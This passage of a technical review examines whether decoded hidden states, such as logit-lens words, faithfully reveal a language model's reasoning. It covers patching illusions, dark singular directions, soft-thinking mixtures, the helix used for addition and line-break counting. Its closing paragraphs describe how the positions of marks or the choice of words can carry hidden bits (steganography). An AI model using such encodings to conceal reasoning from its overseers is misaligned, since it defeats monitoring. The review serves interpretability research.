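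Deletion can also fail to show that the model uses some information. The methods above remove only what a linear probe can read, and the model might read the same information in another way. Removing a single direction is an even weaker test, because other directions can carry the same information. The repeated probes, for example, kept finding parts of speech after hundreds of directions had been removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

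### When an intervention misleads

Instead of deleting information, one can replace it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, stores a hidden state, and inserts it while the model processes another input. Subspace patching replaces only the state's value along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

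Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can make the model behave as though the information had changed even when the model doesn't store the information along $v$. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$, which is $x$.

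The first value is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third normally determines the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third value, because it moves part of the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value into the dormant one.

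Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, John hands something over, and the text breaks off just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces a chosen effect when patched. Patching a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching everything in that part strengthened the preference by 8 percent. When they removed the direction's disconnected component, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. By contrast, patching a direction in the hidden state itself reversed the preference with or without its disconnected component.

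Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the check to the copying network's third hidden value, which the network obviously uses to copy its input. Without its disconnected component, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct hidden value fails the check. They argued that such cases reflect how information is spread over a network. They also pointed out that the suspicious GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of half the preference matters in a model where several components share a task.

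Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so there is no fact about which route the network really uses. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, and the contrast between patching one direction and patching the whole feed-forward part needs an explanation. The practical worry remains that an intervention can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally take.

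Researchers can now partly measure how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions regularly push hidden states outside the range they take on natural inputs. This is harmless if later layers ignore the deviation and harmful if it activates hidden pathways, though whether a given deviation counts as harmful depends on the claim being made. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added units do nothing when the models run normally on the test prompts, but they can influence the answer when an intervention moves the model into an unusual state. Switching them off shows which interventions depended on them.

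When DAS searched for the direction that decides between "he" and "she" in these altered models, 81 to 100 percent of its successes used the planted pathways, provided the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on such activity. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen barred from the most obvious directions, where about 30 percent of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. Their test caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted cases in which single units behaved abnormally, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which only the combination of units was unusual.

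This is a reason to test a decoded "30" by replacing the whole state with one from a natural run, rather than by pushing the state along a direction optimised to change the answer. Flexible tools need particular care. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any model to any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps predicted the effect of interventions with over 80 percent accuracy even in untrained models with random weights.

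### From a decoded word to the reasoning

Anyone who reads a model's reasoning off its decoded states relies on four premises, usually without stating them. Different evidence would defeat each.

1. The state decodes to a word. A control would defeat this if the decoder produced equally convincing words from random states, as would a second, equally reasonable decoder that gave a different word.
2. The word captures what is in the state. This fails if states that decode to the same word differ in some other way that a probe can recover.
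3. Later computation uses what the word captures. The evidence against it would be that replacing the captured part changes nothing, or that deleting it does no more harm than deleting random directions. A null result is not quite final, because other components sometimes take over when one is disabled.
4. Later computation uses it with the word's meaning. In the crossword problem, the test is to swap "30" for "50". If the answer changes but doesn't rise by 20, the state matters, but not as that number.

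The argument's conclusion is that reading the decoded words reveals the model's reasoning. A probe can show that the words are present, which supports only the first step of the argument. An intervention that merely breaks the model's answer shows at most that the state is used, not that it is used as words.

The claim that the word captures what is in the state is stronger than the conclusion needs. A state can hold any amount of material that the model doesn't use without making the words misleading. The conclusion needs only the weaker claim that the model uses nothing the words omit, which can be checked by measuring the remainder $I(Y;H\mid D(H))$. But the premises also need to cover other positions, and they don't. The words at one position may be accurate and in use while the model does other decisive work at positions nobody has decoded.

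### Do Llama models think in English?

Meta's Llama-2 models can translate from French to Chinese, although almost 90 percent of their training text was English and only 0.13 percent was Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave them four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", and applied the logit lens at the last position. The final layer correctly gave the Chinese character for "flower". In earlier layers, the top word was the English "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

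The pattern was regular. Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese words for which both the Chinese word and its English translation are single tokens, so they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nearly uniform noise up to layer 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese after that. The English phase also appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. (They avoided the tuned lens because its training to match the final output would have hidden the detour.)

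The obvious reading is that Llama translates French into English and English into Chinese, in which case nuances that English lacks could be lost. Alternatively, the middle layers may represent a concept that belongs to no language, and the nearest vocabulary entry happens to be English because the model was trained on so much English. The logit lens would show "flower" either way, since it can only output tokens.

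Wendler and colleagues looked for a geometric difference by measuring how closely a hidden state aligns with the token vectors in the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. This relative alignment stayed near 20 percent throughout the English phase and rose to 30 percent only when Chinese replaced English. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that hardly affect the token scores but that later layers can use. The researchers concluded that the model's common language is concepts rather than English, though "concepts that are biased toward English".

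That conclusion fits the data but rests on observation alone. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, intervened. They took the last hidden state from a prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and inserted it, at the same layer, into a prompt that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the result depended on the layer:

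| Layer of the inserted state | What the model then writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At this position, the model settles the output language before the concept. A state inserted between those two points changes the language but not the concept. Replacing states can also change the concept but not the language. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the word to be translated, early enough in the network, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

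They then tested whether the concept is tied to a particular language by averaging the states for "book" over prompts in several languages and inserting the average. The model translated better than before, although the average should have been useless if each language had its own version of the concept. The model could also write a definition of the averaged concept. The translation result held for six other models from several developers.

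This rules out separate concepts for each language, but not English as a pivot. If Llama had converted every input into the English word "book", the states would also agree across languages, and averaging them would do no harm. In the layer-by-layer experiment, states from layer 17 on made the model write "libro" in a prompt that asked for Chinese, so they contained the output language as well as the concept. For the same model, Wendler and colleagues found that English rises around the middle layer and that Chinese overtakes it only in about the last five. A state from between these points would typically decode to "book", which doesn't determine whether the output will be Italian or Chinese. If the two languages are equally likely, that alone leaves a remainder of one bit. The two studies didn't run the lens and the patch on the same states, but together they make it very unlikely that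 the English word accounts for everything the model uses.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to transliterate words, or write them in another script while keeping their sound. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the middle-to-upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va", the pieces of the Malayalam word *kaduva* in Latin letters. One would expect "tiger" if the model passed everything through English. The decoded tokens instead follow what the task requires, meaning in translation and sound in transliteration, and appear in the Latin letters that dominate the training text. Gurgurov and colleagues also cite research on Japanese models whose middle layers alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

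They then looked for the components that choose the script. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads (units of the attention part, each with its own weights) while the model answered in romanised Hindi. Doing this at every token switched the answer to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Doing it only at the first token worked on 36 percent, and replacing the outputs of five random heads never worked. The opposite switch, from Devanagari to Latin letters, succeeded on 77 percent. When they silenced the ten most important heads, 20 percent of the Devanagari answers came out in Latin letters, which suggests that Latin script is the default, though other pathways can usually compensate.

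These interventions show that the model controls script separately from most of the content, but not that it uses the romanised pieces as a step, because Gurgurov and colleagues changed the choice of script and not the "ka" or "adu" in the middle layers. They call the lens readings "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence".

A middle-layer state that decodes to "flower" is good evidence of the concept Llama is about to express. The patching studies show that the model uses that concept, but not that it uses the English word itself, and at least the output language has to come from elsewhere in the state. A sharper test would use words with different meanings that share an English translation. French *savoir* and *connaître* both become "know" in English, while German has separate verbs, *wissen* and *kennen*. If Llama translated through the English word alone, it would confuse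 the German verbs whenever the surrounding text didn't settle the choice. If two states both decode to "know" but reliably lead to different German verbs when swapped, the model is using a distinction that the decoded word doesn't contain.

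## Information that a vocabulary projection leaves out

A decoded word could leave out most of the information in a hidden state. A state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. The state can therefore hold nearly 4,000 times as much information as its top token conveys.

Most of this loss comes from looking only at the top of the list. In exact arithmetic, all 100,000 scores would usually be enough to reconstruct the normalised state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how many of the top scores are needed to recover the missing information, using scenes in which only some objects mattered for the answer. The two highest final-layer scores revealed little about the background objects, but a modest number of top scores often revealed their number or colour well above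 chance.

### Why storage size is only an upper bound

A hidden state holds far less than 65,536 bits of usable information. It is computed from the text before it, so it can't contain more information about that text than the text itself does. For a ten-token prompt, that is at most 166 bits. Rounding also corrupts the last bits of each number as layers add to the state. Stored information only matters if the later layers, whose weights are fixed, respond to it.

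*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from an input vector, compared with the theoretical limit. For each text, it optimised the vector until the model could reproduce the text. The most any model recovered from a single vector was 1,568 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with states of 2,048 numbers, fitted 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. A vector of that size, with 16-bit numbers, could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

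An optimiser constructed these vectors, so they are not states that a model produces while it reasons. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that how much text a vector can hold depends on the model that reconstructs the text, and that models lose some of their abilities when they work from a crammed vector instead of the original text. So a model can recite a text from a vector without being able to use the text's content normally.

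### Two states that decode to the same word

A small example shows how a projection can miss something that the model does use. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, the vocabulary has the tokens "30", "40" and "70", and the unembedding matrix has one row for each token in that order:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.001 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.001 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is almost zero, so the third number in the state hardly affects the scores. For example, the states $A = (2, 1, 3)$ and $B = (2, 1, -3)$ differ only in that number.

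| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 2.003 | 1.997 | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| "40" | 0.997 | 1.003 | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| "70" | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Both states decode to "30" with almost the same probability. Normalisation, omitted here, would rescale both equally because they have the same length. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the third number to the second if the third is positive. State $A$ becomes $(2, 4, 3)$, which decodes to "70" with a probability of 87 percent. State $B$ doesn't change and still decodes to "30". If the two states are equally common, the decoded word omits one bit of information that the model uses.

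In a real unembedding matrix, researchers find such directions with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Moving the state one unit along $v_i$ changes the scores by $\sigma_i u_i$, where the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the length of the change. The toy matrix has singular values of about 2.45, 1 and 0.001, and the direction for the smallest lies almost exactly along the state's third coordinate.

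A projection can also miss information that lies in a direction the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes relational information like this, which is in the hidden state from the earliest layers. The paper reports the reverse for the colours of objects. The right colour was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in up to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model, but a trained probe that had to beat a control task detected no colour information in any of the six models.

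### Attention sinks

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's LLaMa2 models (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model). Cancedda called these directions dark, by analogy with dark matter, and expected models to use them for long-range information that would otherwise interfere with predicting the next word.

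Cancedda tested whether the model needs the dark directions by removing parts of the state or of a layer's output and measuring the loss on 405 English prompts. For one early feed-forward block of the 13B model, the loss stayed high until the filter let through even the last 5 percent of directions.

The explanation is the attention sink. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens, even when none of them are relevant to it. Models learn to direct the excess to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. In the 13B model, the early feed-forward block adds a very large vector to this token's state, which attracts the attention. The vector is almost entirely dark, so it doesn't disturb the word scores, and the model removes it in the last few layers.

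Cancedda confirmed this by swapping dark components between prompts at the same token position. The first token's state is identical in every prompt, so the swap changed every state except that one. The swap didn't cause the jump in loss, but filtering only the first token did. Large deletions elsewhere also raised the loss only slightly as long as the sink was intact. Removing 25 percent of the directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones raised it from 2.47 to 2.74.

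*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sink back to a few early feed-forward blocks that strongly amplify any token aligned with a particular direction. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that weakening the sink moderately improved performance, but removing it completely made performance worse.

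Attention sinks show that models depend on directions that barely appear in a vocabulary projection. But they are poor evidence of hidden reasoning, because a vector that is the same for every prompt can't carry information about a particular problem. A reader who overlooks that vector misses part of how the model works but doesn't miss any intermediate results.

### Dark directions and the use of context

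Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked for dark signals that depend on the prompt by intervening on every token except the first. In one experiment, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Language models normally copy the repeated tokens almost perfectly. The researchers swapped dark components between different sequences at the same position, in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this reduced copying accuracy by up to 95 percent. Swapping components from the middle of the singular-value range, chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text, left copying largely intact.

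In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens of a single prompt. Some prompts contained a passage that contradicted a well-known fact, and the right answer was the one in the passage. Others were yes-or-no questions that the model had to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Qwen3-8B preferred the right answer when the researchers shuffled components in layers 20 to 23.

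| Dataset | Source of the answer | No change | Dark components shuffled | Middle components shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | passage | 88 | 22 | 81 |
| ConflictQA | passage | 98 | 54 | 99 |
| Cities | memory | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| Sports | memory | 95 | 93 | 81 |
| Celebrity | memory | 96 | 95 | 80 |

The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the NQ-Swap figure fell from 83 to 65 percent and the ConflictQA figure from 96 to 92. Strengthening the dark components made both models rely more on the passage, although in Llama this reversed at higher strengths.

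These results are compatible with Cancedda's, because exchanging dark components barely changes the average loss on ordinary text, and an average can hide the collapse of a single ability. Scrambled position information could explain the damage from shuffling within a prompt, but not the result of the copying experiment, in which every component stayed at its position. At least in Qwen3-8B, then, the dark directions carry text-specific information that the model needs for copying. The mechanism is unknown, but Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that this information steers attention heads, so it may be more like a pointer than an unspoken thought.

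### Neurons that regulate confidence

A direction that doesn't affect the scores by itself can still change the output through normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that GPT-2 and several other models use this effect. In the smallest GPT-2, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768. Six neurons in the feed-forward part of the last layer write almost exclusively to the directions beyond this drop.

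In the toy model, the state $(2, 1, 0)$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and "30" gets a probability of 67 percent. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the third number, and the normalisation step then shrinks the state back to its previous length. This shrinking multiplies all three numbers by about 0.6, so the scores become roughly 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the probability of "30" falls to 54 percent. The neuron has made the model less confident without favouring any word or changing the order of the tokens.

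Stolfo and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the loss through the normalisation scale. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, first with the scale free to change and then with it frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For the six confidence neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. Similar neurons exist in LLaMA2 7B, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

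On repeated text, where GPT-2 becomes very sure of the next token, one of these neurons reduces the model's confidence. When researchers held the neuron at its earlier average, the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but confident mistakes less severe. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such neurons also suppress copying from the context, and that disabling them significantly changes what models write.

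The logit lens captures part of this because its formula includes normalisation, and the probability of "30" falls in the lens as well. A list of top words without probabilities would show none of it, because the list omits the degree of confidence, which the model uses here alongside the word.

### Small directions can still decide the word

The smallest singular directions can still affect which word a model predicts. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both scores equally doesn't change which of the two is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between their scores can.

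Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the score of token $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The total movement of the scores, $D$, and the approximate change in the prediction, $F$, are then

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i<j}(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}p_i p_j(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2$$

$D$ counts every pair of tokens equally, and almost all pairs consist of implausible tokens. $F$ gives most weight to the most likely tokens. A direction has a small singular value if the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, but "cup" and "glass" may still differ along it.

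Xu tested this on the final hidden state of ten models with up to 8 billion parameters by replacing the component in the bottom 5 percent of directions with its average over other texts. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the prediction several times as much. The replacement changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

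At the last layer, these directions therefore help choose between close alternatives, and some of their content is visible in the exact probabilities. Xu didn't test earlier layers, where Kuleshova and colleagues' results suggest the directions may serve other purposes.

### Mixtures of token embeddings

One way to prevent a latent state from carrying information outside the vocabulary is to build it out of tokens. *Soft Thinking* (2025) does this without any training. Instead of the embedding of one chosen token, the model's next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

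$$\tilde e_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $p_{t,i}$ its probability at step $t$. Implementations drop the least likely tokens. If the model assigns 60 percent probability to "30" and 40 percent to "40", the next input lies between the two embeddings. This was meant to let the model pursue both possibilities in parallel, and *Soft Thinking* reported higher accuracy with shorter reasoning.

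An input made by mixing token embeddings can always be read as words, but the weights in the mixture are continuous numbers. Mixing the same two words 60 to 40 or 55 to 45 ranks them in the same order, yet a model could in principle treat the two mixtures differently. Different mixtures can also produce the same input vector, because there are far more tokens than numbers in an embedding. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) notes that these inputs can't leave the region that the token embeddings span, and that models can't make use of every point within it.

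Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether models use more than the top token. They collected nearly a million Soft Thinking steps from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics. At each soft step they analysed, they compared the model's next prediction after the full token mixture with its predictions after the top token alone and after the runner-up alone. The mixture usually gave almost the same prediction as the top token and a very different one from the runner-up.

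Many natural mixtures consist almost entirely of one token, which would produce this result even in a model that used the weights faithfully. Wu and colleagues therefore also set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand, at steps where the two tokens led to different continuations. The logit lens showed both continuations becoming more prominent over the first two or three layers, after which the weaker one faded as the stronger one took over.

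Accuracy gave little sign of parallel reasoning either. Over eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking averaged 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 percent on three 32-billion-parameter models, compared with 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 percent for ordinary sampled reasoning. Adding random noise to the weights raised the averages to 79.6, 83.0 and 83.4 percent. The small gain over ordinary sampling may come from mixing, because the noise stops the model from always following its top token while the input remains a blend. Wu and colleagues also found that at some steps the mixture led to a different continuation than the top token did.

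Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, replaced single mixtures with their top token during QwQ-32B's reasoning. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the mixing weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 96 to 4 split between two tokens, so the mixtures contained little beyond the top token for the model to use. A similarity of 0.996 also allows two states of equal length to differ by 9 percent of that length, which could matter if the difference lies in the directions that Xu or Kuleshova and colleagues studied. Wu and colleagues' comparison of predictions is better evidence here.

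Training can change what the mixtures contain. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, first compress each piece of a written solution into a hidden state $h$, then convert it into a mixture:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h/\tau), \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread over the tokens. The model then learns to produce these weights step by step. On four sets of school-level maths problems, a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained this way averaged 55.8 percent with about 10 latent steps, compared with 53.8 percent with about 57 tokens for the same model trained on written reasoning. When Deng and colleagues fed back raw hidden states instead of mixtures, as Coconut does, the average fell to 47.7 percent. Restricting the latent tokens to the vocabulary helped, possibly because the model's lower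 layers had only received token embeddings before.

To check for parallel reasoning, researchers wrote several alternative solutions to each problem and measured how much weight the mixtures gave to each solution's tokens. On average, the weight was spread over three to four solutions. This contrasts with the results for models without such training, but it only shows that the alternatives are present. Different solutions to one problem also share many numbers, so a token can count towards several of them. Deleting everything but the top token from each mixture and measuring the accuracy again would show whether the model uses the weaker tokens.

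Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the clearest case of a model that needs its latent states. They trained small networks from scratch, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, to find paths through a graph. When projected onto the vocabulary, the latent states gave most weight to the correct next node and some to competing nodes. Removing the latent steps cut a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. But this removed the correct node as well as the competing nodes, so it doesn't show that the network needed the competing ones.

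## Numbers, counts and positions

When a model answers a sum correctly, its final hidden state necessarily decodes to the right numeral, but the numeral doesn't show how the model calculated it. Researchers have worked out much of the calculation for small sums, and it uses angles rather than written digits.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. Each model has a single token for every number involved.

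They collected GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360 after the lowest layer and looked for patterns that repeat as the number grows. Strong patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The states also had a component that rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens, and modelled the state for a number $a$ as

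$$h_a \approx C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

The fitted matrix $C$ maps the nine values of $B(a)$ into the hidden state. Each cosine and sine pair is a point that goes round a circle once each time $a$ increases by $T$. The linear component stretches the circles into a helix.

To add two numbers in this format, the model has to add their angles. The table shows this for 37 + 48, leaving out full turns.

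| Period | Angle for 37 | Angle for 48 | Sum of angles | What this says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | it is 85 or 185 |

The straight-line component rules out 185. With exact angles, the last circle would make the first three unnecessary, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 5 degrees turns 85 into 86. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, and the same error is too small to change the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason. In their preliminary tests, GPT-J's straight-line component was so noisy that adding with it alone would be considerably less accurate.

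In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token of the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer tokens. How the model adds the angles is unknown, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step. The model may use the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, which for the period of 10 gives $(-0.31)(0.31) - (-0.95)(-0.95) \approx -1$, the cosine of 180 degrees.

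They tested the helix by patching. They ran a sum with a wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, patching in the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state, 6.13 for the nine directions in which the states vary most, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole state. Because they had fitted the helix to natural states rather than to its effect on the answer, the patch is unlikely to have worked through one of the abnormal pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

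The helix is less complete for other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, patching in the real state raised the right answer's score by 7.86, while patching in the helix raised it by only 5.16, so the model also uses something about the number that the helix leaves out. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other two models. The roles of feed-forward and attention layers may also vary. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that feed-forward layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, using long periods, while attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd, but in GPT-J the feed-forward layers do most of both.

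### Is a magnitude a meaning?

One could object that "37" means a quantity, so a model that adds this quantity correctly is using the numeral for what it means, however it stores it. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two every hundred. A person who adds 37 and 48 digit by digit is still using 37 as a number.

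For addition, this objection is right, because whether a state is used as words depends on its effect rather than its format. Patching in the helix for another number shifts the model toward the sum that number would give, as one would predict from the decoded numeral. The helix is therefore some of the best evidence that a state that decodes to a numeral can function as that number.

The objection would fail if the circles encoded inconsistent values. For example, the hand for period 2 might indicate an even number while the hand for period 10 pointed to 7. No even number ends in 7, so any numeral a tool printed would be wrong about part of the state. A later layer that checks whether the number is odd could then produce a result inconsistent with that of a layer that adds it to something else. Researchers could test how much this matters by turning one hand and leaving the others alone.

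It also fails when a state contains a quantity that has nothing to do with the word at that position.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so the text moves to a new line when the next word would not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. In its main example, no token in the text gives the line width or the character count. Lines have at most 50 characters, and the current one has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to break the line.

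The model's first layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Several attention heads multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. To see how the model stores the result, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. A linear probe also explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count. Someone who saw only the probe result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

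A curve has two advantages. On a straight line, 150 counts that the model can reliably tell apart would need a very large range of values. A straight line would also make it hard to compare the count with the width. Attention heads compare two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would simply grow with both, and nothing would mark the point where the line is full. On a circle, the result depends on the difference between the two. If a count $i$ points in the direction $\theta_i$ and a width $k$ in the direction $\theta_k$, a head that turns the count by a fixed angle $\delta$ computes

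$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

This is largest when the width exceeds the count by exactly $\delta$. The real curve has more dimensions, but the principle is the same. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. Several heads with different offsets work together, because one alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

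Near the top of the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Deleting the six directions for the count significantly raised the loss only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the count of 42 with other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six directions, with the text unchanged, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. If a tool decoded this state as "called" or "aluminum", a reader would not learn the number that determines the next token.

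The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to interfere with it through the text. In listings of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark a new starting point for the count, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that disrupted the prediction were related to code.

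Not every quantity takes this form. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in three open models. They found similar curves where the model can compute the quantity from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns where it has to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning.

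### Position as a carrier of bits

In the line-breaking task, the model can infer the line width only from the positions of the line breaks, not from the words. The test texts had 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, so the positions of the breaks conveyed up to $\log_2 28 \approx 4.8$ bits.

Any mark can carry information in the same way. If exactly one word in a 16-word sentence is in capitals, its position conveys $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, whatever the word is. Two capitalised words can occupy 120 pairs of positions, which gives 6.9 bits. A writer could hide more bits in the choice of words, which is a more familiar form of steganography.

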